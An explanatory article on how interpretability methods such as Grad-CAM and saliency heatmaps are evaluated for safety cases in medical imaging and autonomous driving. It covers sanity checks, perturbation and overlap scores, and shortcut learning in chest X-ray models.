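# Evaluating Interpretability Methods in Medical Imaging and Driving: Does Safety Require Measuring What Networks Represent?

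## What are interpretability methods, and why do hospitals and carmakers want them tested?

Interpretability methods are techniques for working out what a trained neural network relies on to produce an output. A hospital's network might output the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and a car's might output the outline of a pedestrian. The network learns to do this from examples, through adjustments to millions of numbers, rather than by following rules that a person wrote. An engineer can learn almost nothing by reading those numbers one by one. Many authors call the field explainability, or explainable AI.

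Doctors want more than the bare answer. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, compares an unexplained prediction to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%". *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), which staff of Bosch, BMW, Volkswagen and Audi helped write, describes a somewhat different problem for carmakers. Engineers use a neural network to recognize pedestrians because no one can specify in detail what a pedestrian looks like, but the lack of a specification also makes it hard to argue that the network is safe. They still need to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

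The methods can themselves be wrong, and researchers have seldom checked. The radiology review cites a count of 490 radiology studies from January 2016 to January 2021 that used end-to-end deep learning. Of these, 179 offered some explanation of the model, and only one formally measured how good the explanation was. Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, are images marking the parts of the input that a method identifies as important to the output. Houben and colleagues note that when a heatmap looks odd, it is often hard to tell whether the network or the method that drew the heatmap is at fault.

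### Layers, activations and representations

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains for radiologists how a convolutional neural network passes that grid through a stack of layers. In a convolution layer, a small grid of numbers called a kernel slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each kernel number by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, whose values are high where the image matches the kernel's pattern. One kernel may detect horizontal edges and another vertical ones. A function called ReLU then sets negative values to zero. Pooling layers shrink the maps, and later convolution layers apply their own kernels to the maps they receive, detecting increasingly complex patterns. The last layers combine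 the results into one score per class.

Training sets the kernels. For each adjustable number in the network, the training software computes a gradient, which is how fast the error changes as that number changes. It then adjusts the number slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

A layer's activations are the values it produces for a particular image. Together they make up the network's representation of the image, the pattern of numbers that encodes it. Two X-rays can differ in nearly every pixel and still have almost the same representation, and later layers will then treat them alike. Newer designs such as transformers use other kinds of layers, but they also have activations and representations.

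An explanation can concern one decision or the whole model. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) gives the example of a scan that a network has classed as Alzheimer's disease. A local explanation marks the brain regions behind that result. A global explanation describes the patterns the network uses across all its predictions, often in terms of concepts, which are properties people can name, such as the ragged border of a mole or a red traffic light. Global explanations are much harder to get, and medical imaging studies mostly offer local ones. This matters for safety because a hospital that buys a system needs to know how it will work on patients the hospital has not yet seen.

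### How Grad-CAM draws a heatmap

One of the most common heatmap methods in radiology is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for ordinary photographs. It takes the feature maps of the network's last convolution layer, gives each map a weight, and adds them up:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_k(p)} \qquad\qquad H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A_k\Big)$$

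Here $s$ is the network's score for the class in question, $A_k(p)$ is the activation at position $p$ of feature map $k$, $n$ is the number of positions in the map, and $H$ is the heatmap. The gradient in the left-hand formula is how fast the score rises as the activation at one position increases. Averaging it over all positions gives the map's weight, $w_k$. The right-hand formula adds up the weighted maps and discards any negative values in the sum.

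In an invented example, two feature maps have four cells each. The gradients for map 1 average 0.5, and those for map 2 average −0.25, so activity in map 2 counts against the class.

| Cell | Map 1: activation (gradient) | Map 2: activation (gradient) | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 (0.2) | 0 (−0.4) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 0 (0.7) | 2 (−0.2) | −0.5 | 0 |
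| Bottom left | 1 (0.7) | 2 (−0.3) | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 (0.4) | 0 (−0.1) | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap has one bright cell and three dark ones, which look identical but are dark for different reasons. The top right cell held evidence against the class, the bottom left held evidence for and against that cancelled out, and neither map was active in the bottom right. The averaging also hides the fact that the score was least sensitive to map 1 in the top left cell, which comes out brightest.

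Real maps are larger, though still coarse. The networks in the original paper produced a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches over the full image. Selvaraju and colleagues discarded the negative values so that the maps would mark only what raised the score, and found that the maps picked out objects less well without that step.

The method can help researchers find bias in training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs from an image search engine, but it reached only 82% accuracy in testing. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added photographs of male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, it reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

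### Faithfulness, plausibility and validation

The doctor and nurse heatmaps were apparently faithful. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relies on. The researchers had some independent support for it, because changing the gender balance of the training set changed the result. They also tested faithfulness directly with an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to see how the output changes. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time and recorded how much the model's score changed. The rank correlation between those changes and the Grad-CAM heatmaps was 0.254, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Most people would call that weak, though it was higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 for older methods.

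Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a hypothetical text classifier with an explanation tool that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations, distrust the others, and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew what the model relied on would not need the explanation.

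Medical studies often compare a heatmap with a region that an expert has marked, and the degree of overlap is called the heatmap's localisation. Localisation measures agreement with the expert, not faithfulness to what the network used. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network that classified brain tumours on MRI with about 94% accuracy. The brightest point of its Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the tumour in 27% of all cases and only 7% of pituitary tumour cases. The overlap score alone cannot show whether the heatmaps were poor or the network used something other than the tumour, which is possible in that dataset.

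Validation is evidence that a system does its intended job safely in its intended setting. (A "validation set" in machine learning is different. It is a set of images used to tune a model during development.) Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes an earlier result in which a network for detecting pneumothorax reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drain is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound basis for the decision. A heatmap that highlighted the drain could be perfectly faithful to what the network uses, but the network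 would still be unfit for an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis have no drain yet.

### The pneumonia study of 2018

The best-known demonstration that a model can score well for the wrong reasons is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

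The same model scored 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, both far below its score on the mixture. Pneumonia is no easier to see in the mixture, but the hospital helps predict it, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images carried a pneumonia label and only 1.2% of NIH's did. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, would achieve an AUC of 0.861.

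The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps for this network highlighted a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. The token became the best-known part of the study, but most of the image could also be used to identify the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would have changed little.

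To test whether a pneumonia model would exploit the difference, they built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model scored 0.739 on the training hospitals' images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals' images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than any of the heatmaps, but the study has weaknesses. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, the hospitals' labels came from different procedures, and models trained on a single hospital did not score significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital.

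Much larger networks have since shown a similar sensitivity. Pathology foundation models are general-purpose networks that researchers train on huge collections of tissue images and then adapt to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the representations of such models clustered images more strongly by medical centre than by tissue or cancer type. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises that work, it covered ten models, and the centre could be predicted from the representations of nine of the ten with 93–99% accuracy. The classification errors also followed the centre, which matters because a representation can hold that information without the output depending on it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further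 training made every model it covered more robust to differences between centres, with only small losses in telling tissue classes apart.

### The argument for measuring the check

Findings like these feed an argument that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, put in an early form. They observed that nobody can list every test that a partly self-driving car would have to pass, that people fall back on interpretability for this reason, and that the field judged its own methods by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

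1. In hospitals and on roads, errors are costly.
2. Tests sample only some of the conditions that a system will meet.
3. A model can pass those tests for bad reasons.
4. Developers and users turn to explanations as the check on a model's reasons.
5. So somebody has to measure whether that check works.

A stricter version of the claim adds that tests must measure the representations inside the network, because a few convincing heatmaps apply to only a few decisions.

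Hardly anyone disputes that errors are harmful or that tests are incomplete. Houben and colleagues mention a cycling event or a carnival as scenes that a car's training data may lack. People disagree about how much the incompleteness matters and whether broad enough testing makes up for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves exempt systems with a long record of validation in real use, such as aircraft collision avoidance.

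It is well documented that models can be right for bad reasons, but it is harder than it looks to say which reasons are bad. Zech and colleagues point out that some shortcuts, such as chest drains, reflect medical practice everywhere, so a model that uses them may perform well at every new hospital and still be of little clinical use.

Researchers disagree most sharply about the role of explanations. Some, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argue that explaining an opaque model after the fact is the wrong check for high-stakes decisions, and that developers should instead build models whose workings people can follow from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg respond that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing.

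Even people who agree that interpretability methods should be tested may doubt that it can be done, because no one can directly observe a network's true reasons and compare an explanation with them. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open problem six years later. Researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can change with the task and the model.

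## Why is it not enough to look at example explanations?

A common way to evaluate an interpretability method is to print a few images beside their heatmaps and note that the heatmaps look sensible. Researchers call this anecdotal evaluation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced an interpretability method at one of twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, and one in five tested the explanations with users.

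Anecdotal evaluation is still common in medicine. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 studies published since 2022. They classed 27 as using qualitative assessment, 12 as using expert review, 8 as quantitative and 6 as measuring localisation. None formally tested faithfulness, and the quantitative studies measured other properties, such as how the highlighting was distributed. Researchers in 56 studies checked whether the highlighted anatomy was plausible, but mostly by eye. The two reviews cover different kinds of paper, so comparing them cannot show whether practice has improved.

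*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of standard evaluation frameworks among the main problems for medical imaging as a whole. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) sorts the driving literature by the explanations' purpose, such as monitoring a system or helping to validate it, rather than by how researchers tested them.

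### How examples mislead

Authors choose which examples to print, so readers cannot tell whether those examples are typical. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that this invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not. They also compare looking at the examples to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe. A radiologist who expects a pneumonia network to use the lungs will find a heatmap over the lungs convincing regardless of how it was produced.

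An odd heatmap does not count against an interpretability method unless researchers state beforehand what a bad result would look like. Otherwise, they can say that the method works if the bright area falls on the lung, and that it has exposed a shortcut if the bright area falls on a corner of the X-ray.

Even an honestly chosen picture can mislead. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Ferenc Huszár's example of a network unit that responds to images of random static. Software that searches for the image that activates the unit most may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

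### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that a method can fail. Both rest on the idea that a heatmap cannot explain what a network has learned if it stays the same when the learning is gone. The first test works on the network's weights, which are the numbers that training sets:

1. Draw a heatmap for an image, using the trained network.
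2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and draw the heatmap again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no trained layer is left.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

For Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, this took 17 stages. The researchers also scrambled single layers while leaving the others intact, and got similar results.

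In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the heatmaps could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

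| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Marks how fast the score changes with each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up weighted feature maps | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient, but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backprop, pixel by pixel | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Mixed |

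Guided Backprop's heatmaps barely changed even when all of the network's weights were random. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the heatmaps changed somewhat but still marked most of the handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. People combine Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM to get finer detail, but the sharper heatmaps were less trustworthy than those from Grad-CAM alone.

The mixed result for Integrated Gradients shows how visual inspection can mislead. The method multiplies pixel values by gradients, so the background pixels in images of handwritten digits, which are zero, stay zero in the heatmap. The outline of the digit therefore remains even if the gradients are random, but the signs change, and these show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer. On Inception v3, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps fell to about zero almost as soon as the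 top layers were randomised. When the researchers ignored the signs, as many published heatmaps do, the correlation stayed high and a bird in the photograph was still recognisable.

### Why an edge detector gives similar pictures

An edge detector is an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no trained network, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some heatmaps, Guided Backprop's most of all. They worked out a reason for a very small network, which slides one 3 by 3 kernel over a greyscale image, applies ReLU and adds up the results to get a score $s$. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is:

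$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{u,v\,\in\,\{-1,0,1\}} w_{uv}\,a_{i-u,\,j-v}$$

Here $w_{uv}$ are the kernel's nine numbers, and $a$ is 1 at positions where ReLU passed the value and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends on the image only through the pattern of ones and zeros around that pixel. In an evenly lit area, that pattern is the same everywhere.

An invented example with a single row of pixels shows the effect. The kernel is (1, −2, 0.5), chosen arbitrarily.

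| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Kernel sum | – | −1 | −1 | 2 | −10 | −4 | −4 | – |
| After ReLU | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This network has learned nothing, but its heatmap highlights exactly where the brightness jumps. If that jump were the outline of a tumour, the heatmap would look like a good explanation.

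The explanation is less clear for deeper networks. The plain gradient marks edges in the tiny network but passes the scrambling test in large ones, and Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply when layers are stacked. For Guided Backprop, they cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which suggests that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

### Objections to the tests

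Some later work supports the original results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that every one that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to scrambled weights. Other researchers have found problems with the test itself.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that it rewards noise. One of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare heatmaps is the structural similarity index, which works patch by patch and includes this factor:

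$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much the values vary within each patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how much the two patches vary together, and $C$ is a small constant. For two patches of unrelated noise, $\sigma_{AB}$ is about zero, so the similarity is also close to zero. A method that produced pure noise would therefore get an excellent score. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well.

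Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should sometimes stay much the same when a network's later layers are scrambled. If the early layers pass on no information about a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged. When the researchers scrambled a layer in one such network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. They also tested the methods by blurring the patches that each marked as most important. Guided Backprop was better than plain gradients at finding the patches that affected the output, although plain gradients had done better under scrambling.

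The argument about early layers does not explain why Guided Backprop's heatmaps still barely changed in the last stage of the test, when no trained layer remained. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) suggest an explanation in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Standard test photographs usually show one object in the middle, so even a random network's heatmap may highlight that object because there is little else to highlight. They therefore joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into single images in which only one of the two determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso when the network was trained, but both objects when it was untrained. Their evidence is largely example heatmaps, but because they had designed the task, they knew which half was correct.

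Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. One version averages heatmaps over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise. This made gradient methods look worse and narrowed the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. A second version scrambles the whole network and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes. None of the ten methods was best across the four combinations of network and dataset.

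None of these critics rejects the principle that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass. A pass does not prove much, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out. Grad-CAM passed, although in its inventors' own experiment its heatmaps agreed only weakly with the effect of covering parts of the image. A fail is more informative, but researchers should recheck the task and the similarity measure before discarding the method.

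Researchers still use the test, with varying strictness. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among several and reports that scrambling the last three layers left heatmaps from one of its own new methods almost unchanged (rank correlation of about 1.00). *LAYER* (2025), on low back pain, reports that average heatmap values fell significantly when the weights were random. This is a fairly weak check, because a heatmap can fade everywhere and keep the same pattern. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that locate objects in a scene, which driving systems also do.

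To study a network's representations, researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to read a property from the network's activations. The probe may succeed even when the network has learned nothing about that property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only results that exceed that baseline. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

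### Three levels of evaluation

Scrambling tests are cheap because they need no human participants, but they cannot show whether an explanation helps anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real job with the help of the explanations. For example, doctors might diagnose patients while researchers record whether the explanations help them catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include explanations written by people as a baseline. These studies provide the most direct evidence, but they are also the slowest and most expensive to run.

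Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say how the input would have to change to get a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a computed score, as the scrambling tests do. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate for types of explanation that human studies have already validated, but it also suits immature methods and cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

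Not everyone accepts that human studies should come first. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who argue that participants favour simple explanations close to what they expect over ones closer to the network's behaviour. This is a serious problem when participants only pick the explanation they prefer, because their choice measures how plausible it seems to them. It matters less when they have to predict the model's output, since their predictions can be checked. Radiologists could prefer an edge-like heatmap that fails the scrambling test, so a safety claim probably needs evidence from more than one level.

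### Claims that could turn out to be false

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to make falsifiable claims, meaning claims that some possible result would contradict. They show how to strengthen a vague claim in stages, using the idea that some units in a network respond to particular features:

- "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks work. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" could mean almost anything.
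- If such units matter, researchers should find some. This can be tested, but finding them does not show that the network uses them.
- If the network needs them, switching them off should lower its accuracy.
- If the network needs units that respond to curves, switching them off should lower accuracy on round objects, and by more for units that respond more strongly. If the network instead spreads the feature over many units, removing the shared pattern should do more damage than removing single units.

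The last claim includes a predicted size and direction, and a rival explanation. Leavitt and Morcos had themselves tested a related idea by training networks in a way that discouraged units from specialising in particular classes. They found that the networks largely did not need such units and sometimes performed better without them. Pictures of specialised units had been popular evidence for how networks work.

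In a hospital, the claim "the network looks at the lesion" could likewise become "in 200 randomly chosen scans, covering the lesion lowers the score more than covering an equal area of healthy tissue". The researchers would choose the threshold for success before looking at the results.

This standard is hard to meet, even for methods that intervene directly on a network's internals. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim about the cause of a fault needs a stable component to point to, predictable effects from changing it, and clear criteria for failure. In the paper's assessment, these methods come closer to the standard than others but still have structural limits.

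### What examples are good for

Example explanations take almost no effort to produce and can suggest what to investigate. The heatmaps of doctors and nurses described earlier led researchers to a specific hypothesis about gender, which they tested by changing the training set. Leavitt and Morcos accept this use, noting that one method can suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test. They also call intuition essential and prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one when all else is equal. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise consider it fair to start by checking whether something meant for people looks reasonable to them.

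The objection is to relying on examples alone. Leavitt and Morcos advise authors to show where their examples fall in the full range of results and to include a baseline for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues used pictures to make their case, showing heatmaps for just three photographs, but they included the output of an edge detector as a baseline.

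## How are heatmaps scored, and do the scores agree?

Researchers can score every heatmap in a test set and report the average, rather than showing only a few examples. Most scores are one of two kinds. Perturbation scores test faithfulness by measuring how much the network's output changes when the image is altered where the heatmap is bright. Overlap scores test localisation by comparing the bright area with a region that an expert has marked. A heatmap can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other, and scores of the same kind often disagree too.

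### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the two best-known perturbation scores in *RISE*. They objected to judging heatmaps by the outlines that people draw around objects, because a network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. A heatmap that correctly marked the road would then lose points.

The deletion score works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels, or small patches of pixels, from the brightest in the heatmap to the darkest.
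2. Remove the top few percent from the image, usually by painting them a single colour, and record the network's confidence in its original answer.
3. Repeat until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the confidence against the share of the image removed, and compute the area under the curve.

$$D=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{c_{j-1}+c_j}{2}\,(r_j-r_{j-1})$$

Here $r_j$ is the share of the image removed after step $j$, $c_j$ is the network's confidence at that point, and $m$ is the number of steps. A small area is good, because it means that the confidence fell quickly once the supposedly important pixels had gone. An invented example compares a heatmap's ranking with a random one:

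| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, heatmap's order | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Confidence, random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.575 |

For the heatmap, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.75, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15. They add up to 1.6, and multiplying by the step of 0.25 gives an area of 0.40. This area means little unless it is compared with the 0.575, because some networks lose confidence as soon as any part of the image disappears, and even a useless heatmap would get a small area with such a network.

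Insertion instead starts from a blank or heavily blurred image, restores first the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap, and measures how fast the model's confidence recovers. A large area under the confidence curve is therefore good.

### What to put in place of a removed pixel

A network needs a number for every pixel, so software has to replace pixels rather than remove them. An X-ray with black squares on it resembles nothing in the training data, so the network's confidence may drop because evidence is missing or because of the squares themselves. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed the same problem with insertion. If the first region to appear on a plain canvas is oval, the network may classify it as a balloon. They therefore used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good network can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its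 surroundings.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 heatmap methods on one photograph classifier, using over 2,000 images. They changed only what replaced the removed pixels, such as black, the average colour, random noise or shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was steadier, but 80% of the insertion score built up while the images were still highly unnatural.

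Picard and colleagues proved that the problem arises even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Replacing pixel $i$ with zero changes the output by $-w_i x_i$. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the pixel's brightness. Suppose pixel A has weight 2 and brightness 1, while pixel B has weight 1 and brightness 5. Replacing A with zero lowers the output by 2 and replacing B lowers it by 5, so B matters more. But A matters more when noise is added, because the output rises by an average of 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Both rankings are correct, since turning a pixel black and brightening it slightly are different changes. Filling with zeros therefore favours methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value, such as Integrated Gradients, and noise favours methods that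 use the gradient alone.

This lets developers choose the filling that makes their own method look best. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) shows the effect by reporting results for three fillings. On ordinary photographs, its new method beat the next best by 2.33% with black, 4.65% with the average colour and 12.50% with random values.

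An ideal filling would remove the information in a region and still leave a natural-looking image. None of the existing fillings that Picard and colleagues tested did both. With most of them, the network made confident predictions for images made entirely of filling. The researchers designed a new filling by generating an image that produces almost no activation in the network's second-to-last layer. It balanced the two goals better, but each network needs its own.

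### Removing pixels and training again

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which deals with unnatural images by training networks on them. Researchers remove the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, train a new network on what is left, and measure its accuracy. They train five networks for each heatmap method and each level of removal. If the accuracy falls, the removed pixels held information that the new network could not get from the remaining pixels.

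Some popular methods do badly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to a set of small photographs. When Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop selected the pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of each image was gone. Grad-CAM was among the methods that did well.

Retraining takes a lot of computing. It also means the test examines new networks instead of the one that needs explaining, which is a serious limitation for a safety case about one particular network. Suppose a network detects a collapsed lung by the chest drain. A faithful heatmap would mark the drain, and the researchers would blank it out in every image. The retrained network could then learn to use the edge of the lung and stay accurate, so the faithful heatmap would get a poor score. The 2018 paper acknowledges that when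 several features carry the same information, accuracy may hold up until all of them are removed.

ROAD, short for remove and debias, avoids the retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with an estimate based on its neighbours, plus a little noise, so that the image stays closer to those the network was trained on. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry heatmaps. The experiment on small photographs is consistent with this. One of the methods developed for that paper scored slightly below Grad-CAM under ROAR, and smoothing its heatmaps closed the gap.

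### Comparing a heatmap with an expert's outline

Overlap scores need a region $R$ that an expert has marked on the image. Let $H(p)$ be the heatmap's value at pixel $p$, and let $B$ be the set of pixels whose value is above some threshold. Three common scores are:

$$\text{pointing game}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}\qquad \text{relevance mass}=\frac{\sum_{p\in R}H(p)}{\sum_{p}H(p)}\qquad \text{intersection over union}=\frac{|B\cap R|}{|B\cup R|}$$

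An image counts as a hit in the pointing game if the brightest pixel of its heatmap lies inside the region. Relevance mass is the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls inside the region. Intersection over union is the area that the bright patch and the region share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

These scores can differ widely for the same heatmap. For example, a scan might be divided into 100 squares, with a lesion covering four of them. The heatmap has a value of 10 in one lesion square, 6 in each of 15 squares elsewhere, and zero in the rest. It scores a hit in the pointing game because its highest value is in the lesion, but its relevance mass is only 10/100, or 0.10. With a threshold of 5, its intersection over union is 1/19, or about 0.05.

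| Score | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, insertion, ROAD | Altering the marked pixels in this particular way changes this network's output more than altering random pixels does | Whether another filling would give the same result, and whether the pixels are a medically sound basis for the decision |
| ROAR | The marked pixels hold information about the label that a new network cannot get elsewhere | What the original network used |
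| Pointing game | The brightest point usually falls inside the expert's region | Where the rest of the heatmap lies, and whether the network used the region |
| Relevance mass, intersection over union | The heatmap as a whole agrees with the expert's region | Whether the network used the region |

Overlap scores also can't be computed for many datasets, which lack outlines because experts take a long time to draw them. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that an inspection of the files in MedMNIST, a popular collection of medical image sets, found diagnostic labels but no outlines or boxes.

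### Two large tests on chest X-rays

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight heatmap methods on two public sets of chest X-rays. One set had 10,675 images and outlines of collapsed lungs, and the other had 14,863 images and boxes around pneumonia. To measure localisation, the researchers treated the brightness of each heatmap pixel as a guess about whether it lay inside the marked region, then computed the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is 1 if every pixel inside the region is brighter than every pixel outside it.

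The study's best idea was its lower baseline, a single map made by averaging all the expert regions in the training and validation data. The researchers used this map for every patient without looking at their X-ray. As an upper baseline, they trained networks specifically to find the regions.

| What marked the region | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
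| The same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the region | 0.404 | 0.596 |

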